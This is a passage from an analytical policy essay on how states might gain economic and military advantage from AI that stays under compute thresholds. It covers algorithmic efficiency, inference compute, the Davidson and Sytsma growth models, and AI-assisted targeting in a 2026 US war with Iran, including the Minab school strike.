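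Such a rule might become harder to write as AI systems take over more of the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this shift to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Regulators would then have to distinguish a company's agents that work for customers from those that look for better training methods.

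### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10^26 threshold

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute leading American developers used, because the companies kept the figures secret for competitive reasons. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A few days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had needed fewer than 10^26, and some considerably fewer. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

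If governments had turned the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations into a worldwide ban on larger training runs at the start of 2026, Anthropic could still have trained most of the models it released that year. A government that wanted to use those models in its economy or armed forces would have lost little, and nobody would have broken the rule.

Such a ban might still have had some effect. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a ban might have stopped some of the competitors' models. But if the sixfold estimate is right, a model that took 6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 10^26 a year later, so a ban at that level might delay the strongest models only briefly.

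McCandlish similarly wants regulation to take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models. Sacks objects that it would burden smaller developers and so favor the richest laboratories. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 15 months of progress, after which regulators would face the same problem again.

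### More copies and longer running time

Once a developer has trained a model, the number of copies that can work at once depends on inference compute, the computing power available to run it:

number of agents = total inference compute ÷ compute that each agent uses

If two states have equal models, the one with ten times the inference compute can run ten times as many agents. It could instead run the same number and let each do ten times as much computation per task, for example by trying several solutions and checking them. No limit now in force restricts either choice.

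Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. If both countries had equally good models and used the same share of their chips to run them, the United States could run about seven agents for every Chinese one. China could narrow the ratio to about 3.5 to one by using twice as large a share, but that would leave fewer chips for training and research.

An agreement that slowed work on the next model by limiting research could free compute to run many more copies of the current one. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a limit raises the share of compute left for everything other than capabilities research from 34 percent to 80 percent, so a company with the same chips would have about 2.4 times as much compute for the uses the limit allows. Just over half of its total compute would go to serving customers, and some of the rest would go to things like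 safety research.

More copies help only where people can divide the work. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law, named for the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest must happen in sequence, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

When 90 percent of a job can be split among agents, ten agents finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 agents about 9.2 times as fast. No number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. When only half the job can be split, ten agents are 1.8 times as fast as one, and the limit is twice as fast. A country with 70,000 agents would finish either job only slightly sooner than a country with 10,000.

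A state with far more inference compute can take on many more tasks, but a task made up of dependent steps may take almost as long as before. The work of translating a million intercepted documents can be split almost completely, so an intelligence service with seven times as many agents would finish in about a seventh of the time. But a chemist who has to wait three weeks for a reaction gains nothing from another thousand agents unless there are other experiments to plan. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred of them agree that a photograph shows a missile launcher, that is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred analysts who trained in different places.

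### Specialized systems

Compute thresholds suit large general models, which need the most training, but a system for a single task can be far smaller. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed fewer than 10^22 operations in that time, the level below which MIRI's draft would let anyone train a model without asking. Two of AlphaFold's creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

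A state could build AI systems to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, design new alloys or schedule trains, and hold an advantage in each field without approaching a compute threshold. A red line might still forbid some uses, such as designing pathogens.

Developers can also push a general model toward one kind of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image benchmark. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A rule based on average capability would therefore understate what a model could do in its best field. The overall score predicted results fairly well for most benchmarks, so the understatement is probably modest for general models. It could be very large for a specialized system like AlphaFold, which excels at predicting protein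 structures but can't do most other tasks.

Specialization has drawbacks even when no treaty restricts it. A narrow system usually needs its own data, which for sonar may mean years of recordings that only a few navies possess. Officials must also choose the right task in advance. Poseidon added thousands of warheads to the American arsenal, but they were of little use for the job that Schlesinger came to consider most important. A system trained to recognize one kind of submarine could likewise be of little use once a rival builds a quieter one.

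### Deeper use in institutions

Two states with the same model and the same number of chips can gain very different amounts from them. Suppose the model halves the time officials need for any task on which they use it. A government that uses it for a tenth of its work saves 5 percent of its staff's time, and one that uses it for four-fifths saves 40 percent. A rival whose better model cuts the time by 80 percent would save only 8 percent if its officials used it for a tenth of their work.

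To get from a tenth to four-fifths, a government must put its records into a form that software can read, choose which decisions an agent may make alone, retrain staff and rewrite contracts. Mistakes also spread further when more offices depend on one system. But no threshold measures any of this. Armed forces and whole economies face the same task on a larger scale.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. AI could go from doing a small share of that research to doing most of it while every model involved stayed under every compute threshold.

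The American delay in building cruisers was the same kind of failure. The United States had the money, the shipyards and the legal right to build, but for most of the 1920s it did not use them.

### How long the gains might last

The comparison with ships and missiles is weakest for algorithms, because they can spread much faster. Soviet engineers took about four years to field MIRVs after the first American deployment, whereas a better training method can reach rivals within months, as DeepSeek's innovations did. Suppose two states obey the same compute cap and the American lead of six to nine months came entirely from better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, that lead would be equivalent to about 2.4 to 3.8 times as much training compute. If the method then spread to both sides, both would have stronger AI, but the balance between them would be about the same as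 at the start.

A lead in inference compute resembles a lead in ships, since a rival has to obtain chips, power and buildings to catch up. Advantages from data and institutions may last at least as long. If a ministry has spent five years reorganizing around AI, other states must repeat that work to match it.

Negotiators did eventually limit the buildups that earlier treaties had allowed. They capped heavy cruisers eight years after the Washington treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, seven years after SALT I, would have capped missiles with multiple warheads, but it never formally took effect. AI advances too quickly for such long delays. Even if algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, well below the central estimate, after seven years a training run at a fixed compute cap would match what had once taken 128 times as much compute.

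## How an economic lead could grow or fade

Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, with one a year behind the other. If both grow 3 percent a year, the leader produces about 3 percent more than the follower. If AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, a rate no large economy has ever sustained, the same one-year delay leaves the leader producing 30 percent more. Wang estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. At 30 percent growth, a lead of that length would mean 14 to 22 percent more output, but only if the lead in models became an equal lead throughout the economy.

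A fixed delay is unlikely to produce domination by itself, because the gap stops widening once growth stops accelerating. If growth later fell back to 3 percent, the leader's margin would too. The lead keeps growing only if growth keeps accelerating or the follower falls further behind in time.

### When growth keeps accelerating

A simple equation for accelerating growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*²

where *Y* is output and *t* is time in years. The growth rate is then *kY*, so an economy grows faster as it gets bigger. Let *k* be 0.03, and let the two economies start with outputs of 1.2 and 1.0. At first they grow 3.6 and 3.0 percent a year. If *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, its output after *t* years is *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), which gives:

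| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

By year 25 the leader is growing 36 percent a year and the follower 12 percent. The leader's output becomes infinite before year 28, so the equation can only describe a limited period.

The follower takes about 5.6 years to reach the leader's starting output, and it stays 5.6 years behind for as long as the equation holds. The ratio of their outputs rises only because growth speeds up while the delay stays the same. The example assumes that the two economies do not trade and that no technology spreads between them, and both assumptions favor the leader.

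### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson applies this kind of growth to real countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AGI could do physical as well as mental work, a country could spend its output on more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more. If AGI greatly sped up growth, the largest economy could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

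Trade makes that outcome harder to reach. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc that was three times as large and grew faster. A country therefore has to enter the period of acceleration with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might manage this. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 percent. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took generations. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

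No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Shares of world output would stay the same, so a country with more than half could still extend its lead afterward. Knowing this, its trading partners might accept terms that let it extend its lead while trade continues.

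Davidson finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. A leader has to invent things that followers can copy. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph of the model's performance against computing power made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

American AI would be most valuable when it directed workers and machines, most of which are in other countries. If it showed workers in German factories how to build better robots, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. Competition among American AI companies would push them to make such deals with foreign firms.

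Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading. It would have to forbid profitable sales and accept lower output now in return for a larger share later. Davidson thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

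A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. A country that briefly produced 90 percent of world output might claim most of the rest before others caught up. That possibility is remote, and it depends on the country first getting that far ahead.

### Sytsma's model of two rival economies

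In Davidson's equation, the larger economy always pulls away. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND in which a lead can also fade. It follows a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs, and tracks the gaps between them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps are:

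- *x*, technology: how productive each side's AI and other methods are
- *z*, deployment: how much of the economy's work AI does
- *h*, hardware: the chips, data centers and energy available to run AI
- *κ*, capital: other machines and buildings per person
- *y*, income per person

The income gap combines the others:

*y* = 0.3*κ* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

The 0.3 is the share of income that usually goes to the owners of capital. Deployed AI counts as labor because Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human workers at every task. Technology, deployment and hardware then change as follows:

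d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *ax* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *bz* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μy* + *ch*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* give the leader a temporary head start. The coefficients *a*, *b* and *c*, which Sytsma writes as three versions of *λ*, describe how each gap changes on its own. If *a* is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap in about five years. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap grows faster as it widens. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

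The other coefficients link the gaps. *β* measures how strongly developers learn from using AI at scale. The equation takes the smaller of *z* and *h* because developers learn only from AI they have the hardware to run. Better technology leads to wider use (*ρ*), a shortage of hardware limits deployment (*τ*), and extra income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

In the simplest model of fast capital adjustment, investors immediately move capital to wherever AI has raised productivity, so *κ* and the income gap both equal *x* + *z*. In the slow model, d*κ*/d*t* = *δ*(*y* − *κ*), where *δ* is between 0.07 and 0.12, and capital takes years to catch up with income.

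### When the gaps close

Once the head start is over, whether the gaps close depends on how fast capital adjusts and whether hardware is scarce.

| Capital | Hardware | Gaps close if |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Plentiful | *a* + *b* < 0 and *ab* > *βρ* |
| Fast | Scarce | *a* + *c* + *μ* < 0 and *a*(*c* + *μ*) > *βμ* |
| Slow | Plentiful | *a* + *b* < 0 and *ab* > *βρ* |
| Slow | Scarce | *a*(*c* + *μ*) > *βμ*, and delayed effects of capital do not build on one another |

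With scarce hardware, *b* must also be smaller than *τ*, which is true in all of Sytsma's simulations.

When hardware is plentiful, *ab* measures how fast leads in technology and deployment fade, and *βρ* measures how strongly each lead feeds the other. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so either lead would fade quickly by itself. But *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, so *βρ* (0.81) exceeds *ab* (0.04) and both leads grow. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, in which the leader uses AI more, learns more from using it, builds better AI and so uses it even more.

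Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can also protect the lead, because the leader earns more and so can buy more chips, run more AI and learn more from it. In another example, *a* and *c* are −0.15, *μ* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.2. The gaps then slowly close, because *a*(*c* + *μ*) is 0.015, which is greater than *βμ* at 0.010. If *β* were 0.35, *βμ* would be 0.0175 and the gaps would slowly widen.

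Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop it. If technology and deployment already reinforce each other strongly enough, the gap still widens after the leader's investors catch up.

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. A positive *a* breaks the conditions for every set of values in the simulations, but strong links between the gaps can break them even when *a* is negative.

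### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing the coefficients at random each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run covered 20 years, with 500 runs for each combination of fast or slow capital and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

To choose the ranges, Sytsma drew on estimates of how fast research becomes obsolete for the lower limit of *a*, the spread of smartphones for *b*, and the time it takes to build chip factories and data centers for *c*. Sytsma had no evidence for *β* and *ρ*, so let them vary from 0 to 1.

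The upper limit for *a*, 0.5, also rests largely on assumptions. AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would quadruple this rate, an increase of 3 × 1.4, that half of the added improvement would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of that half would stay with the leader instead of spreading. The product, 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, is about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down.

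The gaps closed in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whatever the head start. A longer head start mainly made the gaps grow larger when they did widen. This table gives the percentage of runs in which the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which would take a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year:

| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
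| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had an intelligence explosion from the start, which made the gaps certain to widen. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should give those runs much less weight.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the other 82, the leader pulled away mainly by spending its extra income on hardware, and in 2 it did so through the development flywheel alone. Roughly 1,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had no explosion. Only about 5 percent of these reached a hundredfold gap, and in more than half the gaps closed. Runs in which the gaps widened but stayed below a hundredfold ended with the leader only about 30 percent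 richer on average. That advantage might bring coercive leverage but would hardly be decisive.

The runs of Sytsma's model without an intelligence explosion are the most relevant to advantage short of superintelligence, because an explosion would probably produce systems that a limit on superintelligence was meant to stop. A state could stay within that limit while buying more chips and running more copies of permitted AI. In the model, this path can lead to dominance, but it seldom does so within 20 years.

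### Early and late responses

Sytsma also tested whether a response could prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and progress in AI. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

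| Response | Strength | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 67% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | Under 1% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | Under 1% | 14% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | Under 1% | 19% |

Even strong denial delayed a hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average in runs with an explosion, compared with 6.9 years in runs without one. This is partly because Sytsma set medium denial to lower *a* by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, so an explosion with *a* at 0.3 continues almost unchanged. A policy that slowed AI research more would delay the gap longer.

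Acting early helped most against an explosion. Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if it began well before the leader was five times as rich. Sytsma concludes that, in general, timing may matter more than strength, but the evidence for this is weaker in cases without an explosion. In those cases, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate even when denial began late.

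It is also unclear how the follower could impose such a policy. With a fifth of the leader's income, it would have to control something essential to the leader's AI industry. Today the United States, which is ahead, restricts China's access to chips.

### Limits of the model

Several assumptions make dominance easier in Sytsma's model than it might be in reality. In the model, copying does not speed up as the gap grows, even though a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. If copying did speed up, the gap could become very large but stay finite instead of growing forever. The model also assumes that the two economies do not trade goods and that neither can form new alliances. Finally, it assumes that AI never escapes human control or fails in use, so the leader can deploy as much AI as it can run.

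An appendix relaxes the assumption that AI can replace people at every task. If some work still needs people, extra AI adds less to output while AI does a small share of the work. This could slow the growth of the income gap, or in some cases increase it, but would not rule out dominance.

Sytsma also does not claim that a richer country could force others to obey. That would depend on institutions, deterrence and political choices outside the model.

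### AI tools and AI agents

In the earlier *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared two versions of the same economy from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI agents can also replace workers and researchers, and their number can grow much faster than the human population. Across 1,000 simulations, the economy with tools grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year, and the economy with agents grew by 5.8 percent. By 2045 the economy with agents was 3.55 times as large on average.

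A few extreme runs pull that average up. The median growth rates were 2.0 and 4.6 percent. After 20 years, an economy growing at the higher rate would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at the lower rate. In 2 percent of runs, the economy with tools grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power could run mattered most, and Sytsma let it vary a thousandfold.

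Economies in which AI agents made up 10 to 50 percent of researchers did only slightly better than with AI tools. Those in which agents made up more than 90 percent had a growth advantage of more than 15 percentage points by 2045.

These simulations give a rough idea of what a country might lose if it banned agents, or could not obtain the chips to run them, while a rival used them freely. They do not compare two countries, and their figures are optimistic because Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and that companies can adopt them without serious disruption.

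### Why a lead might fade

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first may matter less than using it widely. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which nearly every industry can use. They take decades to raise productivity across an economy, because firms have to reorganize around them and need many ordinary engineers who can apply them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States had a broader base of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through more of its industries, and became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

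In Sytsma's terms, Ding expects deployment to matter more than technology. Under Ding's theory, the lasting gains will go to whoever adopts the technology best, so a lead need not fade. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, annual growth is unlikely to approach 30 percent soon, and getting the best models several months late would do little harm.

Followers now get good models quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best models that companies sell. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a commercial model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had stronger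 unreleased models, so the true lag could be longer.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags:

- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of capability.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking and computer security.
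- *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The last comparison suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train models to do well on them. Even a four-month lag can mean a substantial difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the best commercial models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

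A follower also needs the hardware and money to run these models at scale. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It says the best commercial models keep making more valuable kinds of work possible, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up." If the most valuable work goes to whoever has the newest model, the leader could earn enough to pay for the next round of hardware. In Sytsma's model, a lead can grow this way without an intelligence explosion.

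China may still gain more from the models it has. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress" because of government priorities and limits on their industry. Beijing's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets don't show actual adoption, and a device can count as smart without making anyone more productive. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. If the plan works, China could be ahead in what AI adds to its economy even if its models are three months behind.

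### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Much depends on whether *a* is positive, meaning that better AI helps its owner widen the lead. The evidence so far is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

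In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug successor systems.

Both accounts can be true. AI may do much of the research while progress continues at its old pace, for example because the remaining problems are harder. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements, while an executive who has just released four models in seven weeks has reasons to describe progress favorably. The recent speedup in OpenAI's log-perplexity gains supports the executive's account, though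 more chips or better methods devised by people could also explain it. Naam (2026) takes the skeptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

Faster research alone would not make *a* positive, because rivals use AI for research too. The leader gains on them only if its models help it more than theirs help them. Some evidence comes from how far open-weight models trail the leading companies' models. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. These figures, from Raschka, show no sign that the leading companies are getting further ahead in time, at least with the models they sell. But if progress itself is accelerating, a constant lag in days can still mean a growing gap in ability, just as a constant 5.6 years did for the two economies.

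## How permitted AI could change military and cyber power

A country needs years to turn greater wealth into a stronger army, but AI can add to military power more directly by helping armed forces get more from the weapons, sensors and computers they already have. It could do so in four ways. No limit now in force rules out any of them, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced rules.

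| Channel | Main inputs | Military effect | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and targeting | Sensor data, models, computing power | More targets found and struck each day | Accurate records, human review, munitions |
| Autonomous weapons | Drones, onboard chips, software | Larger forces with fewer operators | Factories, parts, hidden targets |
| Weapons research | AI agents, laboratories, test ranges | New weapons sooner | Physical tests, production, training |
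| Cyber operations | Models, inference compute | More software flaws found and exploited | Access to the target, speed of the defender's repairs |

### Maven in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, provides the best evidence on targeting. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then suggests which unit is best placed to strike a target, from which direction and with which munitions. An officer can choose among the options by clicking on a screen. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

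Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. With it, officers can ask for a ranked list of, for example, missile batteries. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list. Work that once took hours or days now takes minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, including Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. They included over 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defense sites and 1,450 industrial sites.

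It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI. The United States had spent decades compiling lists of fixed targets in the region, and the number of aircraft and missiles limited how many of those targets it could hit. Albergotti reports that the military was using AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Maven may therefore have mattered less on the first day than in the following weeks, when officers had to find launchers that had moved and decide what to hit again.

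Faster targeting also puts more pressure on the people who check targets. Suppose 50 officers, each working ten hours a day, check a total of 1,000 targets daily. Each target gets half an hour. If software proposes 3,000 targets a day and nobody hires more officers, each gets ten minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for this review is already "exceedingly small." Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House worries that approval could become a formality because people tend to trust a machine's output.

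The AI system Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. At the overall rates, if analysts examined 100 objects in the time a system examined 1,000, the analysts would get 84 right and 16 wrong, while the system would get 600 right and 400 wrong. A commander in a hurry might still prefer the system because it would correctly identify more objects. Newer models may do better.

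### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, but news organizations and US officials speaking to them have attributed the strike to American forces.

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, the building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American target database still listed it as a military site. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The database dates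 from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In March former military officials told Albergotti that human analysts were at fault. They thought the compound had probably been on an old target list, and that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. In September Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that investigators had found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab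 Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts are partly compatible. People failed to update a record, software could have turned that record into a recommendation, and reviewers then had little time to question it. The later account probably deserves more weight because it draws on an investigation, but the Pentagon had not released the findings as of November 26.

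In September, UN-backed experts went further, concluding that the school itself was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the report.

Speed and accuracy need not conflict, even after Minab, since the same kind of software could check old records against new images. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike. But somebody has to ask for that use and pay for it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also warned that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up existing errors.

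### Strikes and political results

By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted," according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. But in late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections.

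Feldstein thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory." Targeting software can produce more targets, but it doesn't predict whether destroying them will make the other government give in. American officials make the narrower claim for Maven that fast, repeated strikes disabled Iranian forces and kept them from recovering. That could be true even though Iran did not yield.

One war can't settle how much coercive leverage AI targeting provides. Iran's government may have believed it was fighting for survival, and a government in that position may hold out under almost any bombardment. Still, the United States had better AI and far more firepower than Iran, which is much weaker than China, and it did not win conclusively in nine months. That is a reason to doubt that faster targeting alone would give the United States leverage over China.

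### Large numbers of autonomous weapons

A pilot usually flies one drone at a time over a radio link that an enemy can jam. A drone that can navigate and pick out targets by itself doesn't need the pilot or the link, so an army could use as many as its factories can supply. Treasury Secretary Bessent says Trump and Xi have agreed to keep a person in charge of each attack. An army that did this would still need operators, but one operator might oversee many drones.

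Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War why numbers can matter more than quality. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of drones on two sides. Each drone on side *A* destroys *a* enemy drones per hour, and each drone on side *B* destroys *b*. Then:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the sides are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². A side with half as many drones needs each one to be four times as effective to match its opponent. If better software makes a side's drones twice as effective, that side can match a force only about 1.4 times as large as its own.

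This is a problem for a country that leads in AI models but not in manufacturing. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so the United States could have better software and still lose a battle of attrition. But the equations assume that every drone can find and attack the enemy, and having more drones helps less when the enemy hides. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, says automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because soldiers camouflage them.

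In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that AI will soon allow a state to manufacture weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals. They point to slow progress in robotics. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who hold that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts the opposite in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to solve robotics, robots to build more robot factories, and the leader to end up with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The size of the leader's advantage depends largely on how fast factories can multiply. If two states' output doubles every *D* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader produces 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much as its rival. A nine-month lead therefore gives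 it about 1.3 times the rival's output if production doubles every two years, and 8 times if it doubles every three months. Weapons factories do not normally double their output every three months, and AI that could not do most physical work would have difficulty getting them to grow that fast.

### Faster weapons research and the Gulf War analogy

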